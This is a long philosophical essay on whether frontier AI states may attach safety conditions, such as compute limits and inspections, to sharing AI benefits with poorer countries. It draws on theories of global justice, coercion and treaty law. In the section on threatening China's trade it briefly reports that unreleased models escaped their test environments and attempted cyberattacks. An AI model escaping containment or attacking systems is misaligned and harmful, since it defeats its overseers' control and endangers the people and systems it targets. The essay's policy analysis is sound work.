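A country with no AI industry could still suffer from a catastrophe that began in a data centre abroad. Frontier states and their companies choose how much of this danger to create and keep most of the profits, while most of the people exposed to it have no vote on that choice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list the imposition of risk as a further reason for sharing AI's benefits but do not develop the argument.

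Suppose that a frontier project adds one chance in 100,000 each year of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country of 20 million. The expected loss is 200 lives a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies. Compensation for such a risk has to come in advance, because courts that wait for damage would usually award nothing, and after the catastrophe there would be nobody left to compensate.

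Pogge makes a parallel argument about the world economy in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*. He argues that people in rich countries are violating a duty not to harm the poor, because they benefit from a system that foreseeably and avoidably causes widespread misery. They must therefore reduce the harm and compensate for what remains, and both obligations differ in kind from a duty to assist. This difference limits the conditions they can set, because although donors can often attach terms to a gift, a factory owner who has poisoned a farmer's well cannot make compensation depend on how the farmer votes.

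Mathias Risse, another philosopher, disputes the premise. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005), he argues that the global order does not harm the poor and has considerably improved human well-being. A frontier state could likewise argue that AI leaves another country better off if cheaper medicine and better software benefit that country more than the risk harms it. This objection probably reduces the debt without removing it. The factory may bring jobs to the town and still owe the farmer something, particularly if the farmer did not get one of those jobs. In practice, any particular sum would be contentious because experts disagree enormously about the risk.

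The people of a country that refuses a treaty are just as exposed to the danger from AI, so the refusal does not forfeit any compensation they are owed. If Pogge's order of duties applies to AI, a frontier state's first duty is to reduce the danger from its own companies, and this comes before paying compensation or asking other governments to accept safety conditions. A recipient can also owe compensation if it starts a reckless project that endangers its neighbours, and one might then subtract what it owes from what others owe it. But most countries have too little computing power to create much danger, so the amount subtracted would usually be small.

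### Payment for restraint

A state that accepts a compute limit may give up a future industry, skilled jobs and some ability to defend itself without foreign help. If other states keep what it gives up, and everyone gains from the lower risk, the state that accepted the limit has a good claim to payment. Similarly, a landowner who leaves a forest standing for the benefit of a whole valley could reasonably ask for money from neighbours who have already cleared theirs.

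Such a payment is conditional by nature. A state that resumes training models above the limit has no claim to further payment, though it may keep what it earned while it complied. Inspections are hard to object to here, because the payer needs to know whether the state is complying.

One objection is that nobody deserves payment for not endangering others, just as governments do not pay drivers to stay sober. This would be convincing from a government that had also stopped, but one whose companies go on training ever larger models cannot easily argue that the activity is too dangerous for anyone. It might say, perhaps rightly, that its own companies are more careful, but then it should set a standard of care that other countries can also meet, rather than a cap that applies only to them. The objection is stronger against payment under the MIRI agreement, which would hold the United States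 and China to the same limits, although they would begin with far more chips and expertise than anyone else.

These payments would go mainly to states that have AI programmes to stop. A poor country without data centres gives up little for now and would receive little, while a more ambitious government might start a programme to be paid for ending it. The right amount is also unclear. Dennis and colleagues describe tying benefits to safety protocols as an incentive to cooperate, but the smallest payment that secures cooperation may not be a fair one. A desperate government may gladly accept much less than its restraint is worth, and the deal could still be exploitative.

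A frontier state cannot compensate a country for restraint with something it already owes. If a poor country's patients have a claim to a medical model because they need it, a frontier state that offers the model in return for a compute limit is offering only what it owes them. The political philosopher Leif Wenar makes a similar point about rulers who hand out oil money: "No one can be generous by giving someone what they already own." Withholding the model until the government signs may also be a threat, depending on the baseline used to measure the country's loss.

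### The right to science

Article 27(1) of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits." According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic development required access to science. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made this right legally binding on the states that ratify the treaty.

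The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) explains what the obligation involves. States must ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights. They should share the benefits internationally, particularly with developing countries, and regulate how companies under their control behave abroad. The committee names AI as a technology that could support these rights or deepen inequality. The comment also supports the complaint about imposed risk, since its examples of unacceptable harm include harm imposed without properly considering the human rights of those affected.

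The right covers doing science as well as receiving its products. The committee notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration refer to participating in scientific progress, where the English text refers to sharing in it. A compute limit or a ban on certain research therefore restricts the right even if the recipient gets free use of a finished model in return.

This ground is legally weak where it would matter most. The United States, which hosts most of the leading companies, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by it. China ratified it in 2001. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the committee's comments are authoritative interpretations but not binding. Even states that have ratified the covenant may realise the right gradually, within their resources, and they owe duties first to their own populations. A patient in Kenya could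 not use the covenant to make an American company supply a model. The patient's moral claim does not depend on ratification, but it must then rest on something other than the treaty, such as need.

Inventors have rights as well, because both articles protect authors' moral and material interests in what they produce. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that patents encourage research, but says that most intellectual property entitlements are not themselves human rights. *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* (Yu, 2025) examines the committee's criticism of intellectual property and its support for development. The committee wants states to stop high prices from putting essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks out of reach, if necessary by licensing a patented medicine to other manufacturers. Patent licensing would do less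 for AI, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights secret, and permission to use a patent would not give anyone the weights.

The committee allows limits on the right. A limit must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and leave the core of the right intact. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the least restrictive, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Withholding a model that helps people make weapons could easily pass this test, but withholding a crop-disease model because a government had refused an unrelated audit probably could not. There is also a strong presumption against taking away what people already have, so conditions on continued access, which frontier states have most reason to want, need a better justification than conditions on initial access.

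### Different claims for different countries

Who has the strongest claim to AI's benefits depends on which of the five grounds is applied. Malawi has a strong claim from need, a smaller one from contribution, and at present very little AI development to give up. Canada has almost no claim from need, but Canadian public money supported some of the early research on deep learning, the method behind today's models. The UAE is rich and has ambitious AI plans, so its best claim would be to payment for limiting those plans, if it agreed to do so. People in all three countries are exposed to risks from American and Chinese AI development, and all of them have the right to share in science.

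A frontier state could therefore be right to stop payments to the UAE for breaking a compute limit, but wrong to stop medical help to Malawi if Malawi broke the same limit. Governments will find it hard to treat the two cases differently if they put all the benefits into one package with one set of conditions.

### Justice within and across borders

Since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, a central dispute in political philosophy has been how much a state owes to people who are not its citizens. Rawls defended the *difference principle*, which he applied only within a state. It holds that economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. In a society of two groups of equal size, for example, members of the richer group might earn $100,000 each and members of the poorer group $10,000 under one set of rules, but $60,000 and $15,000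 under another. The difference principle favours the second set because the poorer group earns more, even though total income is much lower.

Charles Beitz and Pogge thought Rawls had no good reason to stop there. Beitz argued in 1979 that the world economy is a scheme of social cooperation, and so "we should not view national boundaries as having fundamental moral significance." Pogge wrote in 1989 that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class, which people are born with and did nothing to deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes both passages. It also quotes a reply from Brian Barry, who doubted that trade alone creates duties of this kind. His example was the spice trade, which he said did not unite East and West in a single cooperative enterprise.

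None of these arguments was about AI's gains, so their implications for those gains have to be inferred. If Beitz and Pogge are right, the world should choose the rules for owning, taxing and sharing AI that do most for its poorest people. Subsidising one model would fall far short of that standard. But the standard would not rule out safety conditions. The poorest would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and they would have the least to fall back on in a smaller disaster. A condition would be just if the poorest could expect to do better under rules that included it than under any rules that left it out.

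Rawls gave a different account of international justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that rich societies must help "burdened" ones, which lack the institutions or resources to govern themselves decently, but only until they can. After that, one society may be far richer than another without injustice. Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. That seems less plausible for wealth from AI, which depends heavily on a few companies and the supply of chips.

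On this view, a frontier state might owe a burdened society help with running hospitals or training officials, and AI could be part of that help, but the society would have no lasting claim on AI profits. Rawls also required peoples to keep their treaties and to be equal parties to the agreements that bind them. It would therefore be wrong for a government to join a safety agreement and secretly break it. A coalition would also be wrong to impose a compute limit on countries that had never agreed to it, unless it could justify the limit on other grounds, such as self-defence.

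Nagel went further in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), arguing that a state owes its members justice because it forces them to obey rules and claims to act in their name. No world government does the same, so in his view people in different states owe each other only humanitarian help. By this reasoning, a patient who will die without a cheap AI diagnosis has a claim to it, but a country that wants a fair share of a chipmaker's profits has no such claim. Frontier states could then attach almost any conditions to benefits beyond urgent aid, provided they did not wrong anyone in other ways.

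Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, takes a more moderate position. People under the same coercive state can object to inequality among themselves, because the state must justify its coercion to all of them. People in different states cannot object to inequality alone, though they can still object to being too poor to direct their own lives. A programmer in Ghana could not object merely because AI had made programmers in California richer, but could object if AI left the Ghanaian without a livelihood.

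Critics reply that there is plenty of coercion between states. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, who answer Nagel in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, point to the World Trade Organization, which a government can formally leave, but only at an economic cost that makes leaving unrealistic. A strict AI safety regime would be a better example. A frontier state that sends inspectors into foreign data centres, caps foreign computing power and punishes refusal with sanctions governs foreigners much more than one that sells them software. As it enforces its safety conditions more firmly, it becomes harder for it to claim that it owes the people under them only charity.

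Blake could answer that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. Unlike a national legal system, a compute limit does not determine who owns what or how much tax they pay. It might therefore require a real say over the limit and payment for what it costs, but not equal shares of AI's gains. This position seems the most reasonable, and even it would require giving small states more than most existing proposals do.

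Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, argues that egalitarian principles apply globally and do not depend on coercion by a shared state. He considers it unfair for one person to have worse prospects than another merely because of where they were born. Blake offers a counterexample in which the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world. Its people have some diamonds and are richer than average, but it would be strange if their appearance alone had made the world unjust. The example would fit a country that built advanced AI in complete isolation, but no country at the frontier has done so. American companies train their models largely on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines.

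These philosophers disagree most about large gains that nobody urgently needs, and much less about saving lives, which even Nagel accepts as a duty across borders. A duty to provide life-saving uses of AI can therefore be justified without a full theory of global justice, but it may still conflict with a safety rule.

### When a government breaks the rules and patients pay

Suppose a low-income country joins an agreement that limits its computing power. In return, it receives development grants, discounted chips and free use of a hosted model that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The World Health Organization has recommended software for this purpose since 2021, and many rural clinics have no radiologist. Two years later, inspectors discover that the government has hidden a cluster of chips well above the limit, and under the agreement all the benefits stop.

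The government accepted the grants and chip discounts as payment for restraint, then hid chips. The frontier state may therefore end both, and the government has no good complaint on its own behalf. Citizens will feel those losses too, as they do whenever their government pays a penalty. But the patients did not hide the chips, and their claim to a diagnosis rests on their need, not on the deal. If their country also has a claim based on past contributions or on risks imposed on it, the breach does not cancel that claim either.

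Cutting off the clinics would also be hard to reconcile with the right to science, because the model is critical to health, people already depend on it, and the frontier state could use less harmful penalties. The UN committee devised its test for limits that states place on the right. Applying the test to a foreign provider's penalty goes somewhat beyond its original purpose, but the reasons behind it fit this case well.

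A defender of the cut-off would answer that other people's lives are also at stake. If the clinics never lose anything when a government breaks the rules, governments may break them more often, and a catastrophe would kill patients too. Suppose that 200 more people would die of tuberculosis each year without the model. If a catastrophe could kill all eight billion people on earth, the cut-off would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused by lowering the annual risk by one chance in 40 million. Nobody can estimate a difference that small. A frontier state that reasoned this way could justify almost any penalty by guessing a slightly larger number. It should at least have evidence that closing the clinics' accounts would change the government's behavior when taking away the grants and the chips would not.

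Such evidence may be hard to find. The threat works best on a government that cares about its patients, and such a government is also more likely to respond to milder pressure. A dictator may be willing to let patients die. The penalty would then be least effective where people had the least control over the decision to hide the chips.

The case for a cut-off is stronger if officials are using the clinics' accounts to help run the hidden cluster. Even then, the provider could close those accounts and give the clinics a model that only reads X-rays and runs on a local computer. The government would gain nothing useful for its cluster, and the patients would still get their diagnoses.

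## Whether a conditional offer is coercive

A frontier state could punish a government for breaching a treaty by cutting off a clinic's tuberculosis model. It could also use the model before any treaty exists, by offering it to the country's clinics only if the country accepts a compute limit. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could use benefit sharing in this way to force poorer countries into deals that harm them in the long run. An official of the frontier state would reply that the country isn't being forced, because it can decline and its clinics will be just as they were before the offer. This reply assumes that the clinics' situation before the offer is the right point of comparison.

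### Threats, offers and baselines

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises. Suppose a frontier state wants a recipient not to train models above a cap. In simplified form, Nozick would say that it coerces the recipient if and only if:

- it aims to keep the recipient from training above the cap;
- it communicates a claim to the recipient;
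- the claim is that it will respond to such training in a way that makes training less attractive than holding back;
- the recipient finds the claim credible;
- the recipient holds back;
- it does so partly to make the response less likely.

The loss of an ordinary discount could also make training less attractive, so something more must separate coercion from commerce. Most philosophers have looked for it in the difference between threats and offers. A proposal is a threat if the outcome that the recipient likes less is worse than the *baseline*, the recipient's situation without the proposal, and an offer if it is not. A robber's victim would normally keep both money and life, so the robber is making a threat. Someone who turns down a travel agent's package goes without a free holiday, as people normally do, so the agent is making an offer. A poor country that refuses inspections goes without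 a subsidised model, as it did before, so by this test the frontier state has also made an offer.

Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave's owner beats him every day, then one day says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual. But the owner has no right to beat him at all, so compared with what ought to happen, it is a threat.

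*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands an unpleasant task as well. If the dealer morally ought to supply no drugs, the addict is no worse off than under the moral baseline, but Nozick still considered the demand a threat. He therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the usual and moral baselines differ. That is the moral baseline for the slave, who would rather not be beaten, and the usual one for the addict, who would rather have the usual deal.

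Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard treatment, uses a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Both conditions require moral judgement. For example, a threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but the same threat would not excuse a murder.

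Zimmerman objects that this turns a dispute about freedom into one about justice. If we must know what the slave is owed before we can say that he is coerced, calling the proposal coercive adds little to calling it unjust. Zimmerman keeps the expected baseline and accepts that the slave has received an offer, but calls it a *coercive offer*. In such an offer, the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible starting point, and the proposer actively prevents the recipient from having it.

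In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and then offers him a bad job that will keep him from starving. In a variation, the owner of the island's only other factory finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Both offers are exploitative, but only the kidnapper's is coercive, because the second owner did nothing to keep the man off the mainland.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose a rich country has never interfered with a poor one, but owes it help because its people are in need. If the rich country makes that help depend on a compute limit, this is a threat under Wertheimer's first test, but under Zimmerman's account it looks like the second factory owner's offer. If the rich country has also stopped others from selling chips to the poor one, it is closer to the kidnapper.

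Some proposals combine a threat with an offer, and philosophers call these *throffers*. The MIRI agreement is one, since states that join would get AI infrastructure and those that refuse might face sanctions. Sanctions would leave a state worse off than before, so under the usual test a throffer counts as a threat, even if the package for those who accept is generous.

All these accounts focus on how a proposal changes the recipient's situation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls them "coercee-focused" and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. Older writers tended to favour the coercer-focused view and thought of coercion as the power to enforce one's decisions. In 1966, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas defined force by what happens to someone no matter how stubbornly he resists. A government that turns down a subsidised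 model can go on training its own, but under the MIRI agreement even a stubborn one could not, because the coalition would be prepared to suppress its work if it posed a threat. This comparison does not depend on a baseline, but it identifies only the harshest proposals as coercive.

### The case against conditional offers

The objection that conditional sharing is coercive has four premises:

1. The recipients are entitled to the benefit.
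2. Withholding what they are entitled to unless they comply is a threat.
3. They have no acceptable alternative to complying.
4. Consent obtained by such a threat does not make the terms legitimate.

If all four are true, a frontier state cannot justify a compute limit by saying that the recipient agreed to it. The limit might still be a good idea, but the state would have to justify it some other way.

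A critic can object that even if a country is entitled to help, it is not entitled to a particular AI model from a particular state. The United States might send vaccines to Malawi instead, or Germany might pay for radiologists. This is a good reply to the view that a country is entitled to whatever a frontier state offers, but it does not permit all donors to refuse help, and it works less well for debts to particular people, such as unpaid data workers. The claim of entitlement therefore holds for some benefits, including urgent medical uses when no other help is coming, but probably not for a discount on the newest chips.

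Zimmerman's distinction is the main problem for the claim that withholding is a threat. A donor that has not yet helped does not seem to threaten anyone by naming its terms. But Zimmerman also discusses a debtor who offers to pay a long-overdue debt, which the creditor has given up hope of recovering, if the creditor does a disagreeable job. Zimmerman counts this as coercive because the debtor is the one keeping the creditor from having the money. A company that used people's work without paying them is in a similar position to the debtor if it later makes payment depend on their government's policy. A rich country that has merely failed to help the sick is closer to the second factory owner, so whether it threatens them depends on accepting a moral baseline.

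One reason to use a moral baseline here, even if it makes coercion partly a question of justice, is that nobody should gain bargaining power by neglecting a duty. If a rich country ought to have supplied a tuberculosis model years ago, it can now trade the model for a compute limit only because it failed to do so. A baseline that treats this failure as normal would reward the country for it.

Threatening to stop a benefit can be coercive even when nobody owes it. Zimmerman repeats an example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his demand is just, but his threat is still coercive because the college has come to expect the money. Similarly, a frontier state might give a health ministry free access to a model for five years and then demand inspections. The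 ministry would have grounds to complain of coercion that a country offered the same terms from the start would lack.

Whether recipients have an acceptable alternative is partly an empirical question. Zimmerman gives a rough formula for how much must be at stake. A proposal coerces someone into doing A only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n,

where u is the value of an outcome to that person, T is the threatened consequence and n is a threshold. The threat "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" falls below any sensible threshold. Zimmerman does not think that anyone can say exactly where the threshold lies.

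Suppose that a hosted model is worth $100 million a year to a country and a compute limit would cost it $20 million, so complying is worth $80 million. If the country would otherwise have no model, refusing is worth nothing, and complying leaves it $80 million better off than refusing. If a free open-weight model would do 90% as much good, refusing is worth $90 million, and the government should refuse. But if the frontier state also punishes refusal with export controls that cost the country $150 million, refusing is worth minus $60 million. Complying then leaves the country $140 million better off than refusing, even though the open model is still available.

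This suggests that a subsidy alone will often not be coercive, especially as open models improve, but it may be for a ministry that has rebuilt its services around one provider. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line between Congress's offers to states. In 1987 it allowed Congress to withhold 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol, which put less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget at risk. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds, worth over 10% of an average state's budget, to make them expand the programme. Chief Justice John Roberts called that threat "a gun to the head". Poor countries have no such court to protect them from a frontier state.

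Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the premise about consent. He wrote in 1651 that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and a practical argument supports him. Many wars end when the losing side signs an agreement under threat of something worse. If such agreements were not binding, the winner would have less reason to stop fighting. A poor country might also prefer a treaty it signed under pressure to no treaty at all.

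But an agreement can be worth keeping without being fair. A defeated country may have good reason to honour a peace treaty, because breaking it would restart the war, even though the winner has no right to the province it took. Likewise, if a compute limit reduces the risk of catastrophe, a country may have reason to observe it whatever pressure it was under when it signed. The frontier state then has to justify the limit by the danger it prevents, not just by the country's agreement, and should be ready to revise it if the danger turns out to be small.

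### Why a stronger claim makes conditions harder to defend

The objection creates a dilemma for anyone who offers conditional benefits in the name of justice. If the recipients have a strong claim to the benefits, withholding them looks like a threat. If the recipients have a weak claim or none, the frontier state can withhold the benefits without wronging them, but then it is exchanging benefits for cooperation and should not describe this as giving people their due. A government might therefore present a package as a matter of justice to win praise, then call it a voluntary favour when asked why it can be withdrawn.

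One way to answer the charge of coercion is to divide the package. A frontier state could give the clinics their model unconditionally because the patients have a claim to it, and offer discounted chips in return for inspections because nobody has a claim to the chips. A second answer applies when the benefit is payment for restraint. A country has a claim to that payment only if it complies, so the condition is part of the claim.

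Neither solution helps with the most tempting kind of offer, in which a frontier state uses something people urgently need to get a concession from their government. Someone concerned mainly with safety might favour such an offer because it may well work better than one involving only luxuries.

### When the recipient should comply anyway

A defender of conditions could answer the objection by saying that not every demand is for a favour to the frontier state. No government has a right to endanger other countries, so a condition that only requires it to stop doing so takes away nothing it was entitled to.

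This reply concerns what the recipient owes, whereas the first premise concerns what the provider owes. The table separates these obligations by pairing two benefits with two demands. One demand is that a government accept a cap on a university's small, harmless computing cluster. The other is that the government shut down a state laboratory that is using AI to design dangerous pathogens.

| | Demand: cap the harmless cluster (not already owed) | Demand: shut down the pathogen work (already owed) |
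|---|---|---|
| **Benefit: a tuberculosis model for clinics (owed)** | A threat: patients lose their due unless the government gives up something it may keep | A just demand backed by an unjust penalty, unless nothing milder would work |
| **Benefit: discounted chips for a new data centre (not owed)** | An ordinary bargain, though its terms may be unfair | An offer: the government is paid to do what it should do anyway |

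When the chips are offered in return for ending the pathogen work, the recipient is more open to criticism than the country making the offer, because it would be requiring chips from other countries in return for not endangering them. Those countries may still be wise to provide the chips, but a policy of doing so could encourage other governments to start dangerous projects.

Even if the clinics' access to a model is conditional on ending the pathogen work, the patients keep their claim to the model's benefits, just as they would if their government had hidden chips. The frontier state can still refuse to sell chips to the pathogen laboratory, because those chips would add to the danger.

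Most safety conditions also require countries to do more than avoid endangering others. DeepSeek-R1's training run caused no catastrophe, but the MIRI agreement would prohibit another run of that size. A country that wanted to train one more such model could reasonably deny that it was endangering anyone.

The cap may still be justified in the same way as a speed limit. Driving at 60 miles an hour on an empty road may be safe, but the police cannot judge each driver's skill, so everyone must keep to the same limit. A fair general rule can create a duty that did not exist before. But only a government that keeps to the cap itself can use this argument, as with refusing to pay for restraint.

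Suppose a country is running a reckless project. Immanuel Kant thought that coercion could be justified when it prevents a violation of someone's rights, as a "hindrance to a hindrance to freedom", and an embargo on the project would fit that description. Wertheimer's test has the awkward implication that threatening the embargo is not coercive if the country deserves it, because the embargo would leave the country no worse off than it ought to be. Many people would find it more natural to say that the threat is coercive but justified. That description is also more useful in practice, because the frontier state would then have to show, preferably to somebody other than its own officials, that the project is dangerous and that milder measures would fail.

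### Imposing controls in order to lift them

Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could make a threat look like an offer. The state would first place new restrictions on trade in technologies that would otherwise have spread through the market. It would then offer to ease them in return for an agreement that includes some benefit sharing but mainly protects its own lead.

Suppose a country buys 20,000 advanced chips in one year, and the frontier state limits it to 5,000 the next. In the third year, the frontier state offers to raise the limit to 15,000 if the country accepts inspections. Compared with the second year, the country gains 10,000 chips by agreeing and loses none by refusing. Compared with the first year, it loses 5,000 by agreeing and 15,000 by refusing. The frontier state can call its proposal an offer only because it chose the second year as the baseline.

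A baseline that follows whatever has become normal can be manipulated in this way because people get used to controls. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought such a baseline was unreliable for other reasons too. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's own contribution.

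For AI chips, it therefore matters who would have sold them. Without the United States, no country could buy American chips, so an American refusal to sell them resembles the merchant's higher price. But the United States has also worked with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict what their companies sell. A buyer who could otherwise have dealt with those companies has lost an option that the United States did not provide.

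Zimmerman reaches a similar result by asking whether the proposer prevents the recipient from having a better starting point. In one of his cases, also from Lyons, a dictator takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time as rewards for disagreeable tasks. In another, someone quietly buys up the world's penicillin and offers it to an infected man at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to call this offer coercive. If all the other penicillin had been destroyed by accident, he would call the same price exploitative but not coercive.

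Zimmerman also thinks intention can matter. One prosecutor charges a man with drug trafficking because the evidence is strong, and only later thinks of offering a lighter charge in return for information. Another has weak evidence and brings the same charge to frighten the man into a deal. Only the second prosecutor's offer strikes him as coercive. A frontier state is like the first prosecutor if it restricts chips because it thinks they are dangerous and later agrees to relax the restriction under inspection, and like the second if it restricts them to have something to trade.

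Governments rarely admit to the second motive, but what they accept in return for lifting a restriction is some evidence of it. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August the administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after President Trump had first asked for 20%. By December the administration had also approved sales of the H200, a more capable chip.

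The chipmakers made these payments, so the payments did not coerce China into an agreement. They still weaken the claim that the controls were purely a precaution, because giving the US Treasury a share of the price does not make a chip safer. Inspecting the buyers' data centres would at least have addressed the danger.

Both countries did something similar with the rest of their trade, quickly escalating restrictions on each other during 2025 and then negotiating to remove them, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). When each government can present the removal of a recent restriction as a concession, it is hard to say what either has given up. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. If the United States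 chooses the transactional approach, other countries will have more reason to suspect that any new control is meant to be lifted in exchange for concessions.

Supporters of export controls can fairly reply that a country that relaxed every control before negotiating would have little left to offer. This justifies keeping a control that already has a good reason behind it, but not inventing one to bargain with. A useful test is whether the frontier state would have imposed the control with no deal in prospect, and whether meeting its condition would remove the reason for the control. A restriction on chips that might train dangerous models passes if the state offers to lift it in return for inspections that can show the buyer is not training any, but fails if the state wants a vote at the United Nations instead.

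### Threatening China's trade

On 6 October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib published an openly threatening proposal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for frontier AI development to slow down, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

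Goldstein and Salib had made a friendlier proposal a year earlier. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) argued that both countries would do best to back a single leading laboratory. China could have declined that proposal and been no worse off, but if it declined a deal offered under threat of trade restrictions, it would lose trade it already had.

Throttling is therefore plainly a threat by the expected baseline. The moral baseline gives a less certain answer, because it depends on which trade the United States would cut. China has no obvious claim to America's best AI chips, which might speed up the development that the deal is supposed to slow. It has a better claim to ordinary trade, because both countries belong to the World Trade Organization and have promised each other access to their markets, with an exception for essential security interests. Cutting trade in toys or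 farm goods would also hurt workers in both countries who have nothing to do with AI.

Wertheimer's second test is harder to meet because China can retaliate. In 2025 it answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A government that can retaliate on that scale probably has a reasonable, though expensive, alternative to giving in. The same threat against Malawi would be much more coercive. If China refused to give in, Nozick would say that America had only attempted coercion, because he thought coercion had to succeed.

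The proposal's best feature is that the deal would be mutual. If rapid AI development endangers everyone, both governments already have a duty to slow it, and a government that slows its own companies is in a much better position to press others to do so. A fair test is whether Americans would accept the threat if China made it. China might, for example, offer to slow its own laboratories and threaten to stop exporting rare earths unless the United States did the same. Anyone who thinks the danger of AI justifies the American threat should probably think it justifies this one too.

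China would have to believe that the deal was mutual, and there are signs that it would not. In September 2026 Amodei argued for a global slowdown while also urging the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. ABC13 Houston's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the call. Two days later the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who saw the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading. But Amodei had combined a general restriction with one aimed at China, and a Chinese official could easily conclude that only the restriction on China would last.

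The distrust is mutual. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, doubts that the Chinese government is willing to make robust AI commitments and keep them. If this is right, a threat might lead China to sign an agreement without changing what happens in Chinese data centres. The coercion would then have done harm without reducing the danger that was supposed to justify it.

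### Coercion in treaty law

International law uses a much simpler test for coercion than the philosophers do. Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. This makes little difference here, because in 1973 the International Court of Justice treated the rule as part of general international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

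When governments negotiated the convention, nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Many of them had recently been colonies and feared that richer countries would dictate their treaties without using military force. Western governments replied that the idea was too vague and would put many treaties in doubt, since states nearly always negotiate under some kind of pressure. The nineteen did not press their amendment to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration that condemned military, political and economic pressure to conclude treaties but does not make a treaty void.

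The court has also been reluctant to treat economic pressure as unlawful in itself. In the 1980s the United States ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then stopped all trade with it. The court ruled in 1986 that these measures did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but that the trade embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A small state worried about economic pressure may therefore get better protection from a specific promise in an earlier agreement than from the general law of coercion.

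Almost no treaty based on a conditional offer of AI benefits would be void under article 52. A country could not void a treaty on the grounds that a frontier state had withheld a model, refused to sell it chips or threatened to restrict its trade. The law might treat the MIRI agreement differently if its coalition threatened to bomb the data centres of a state that refused to join. Without the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, such a threat would probably be unlawful, and the state's consent would have no legal effect.

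A scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) shows that the rule can also hinder safety. An American company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will soon lead to AI far above human level, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the United States accepts an agreement under which China monitors mainly American AI development. The agreement might also give China older American models or a share of the economic gains.

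Here the frontier state is the one under threat, and it shares benefits under a deal it would rather not have made. The agreement could prevent a war and slow down a dangerous technology. But the Charter allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, though many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack. Building a powerful AI system is neither, so the agreement would probably be void, and the United States could lawfully abandon it once it no longer feared war.

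## How a voluntary deal can still be unjust

Suppose a frontier state makes a poor country an offer without threatening it. The frontier state owes the country none of what it offers, has not restricted its trade beforehand, and would leave it alone if it refused. The country's government studies the terms and signs. The deal is not coercive, but critics of conditional sharing can still object that the frontier state took unfair advantage of the country (*exploitation*) or gained a power over it that nobody can check (*domination*).

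### Taking nearly all the gain

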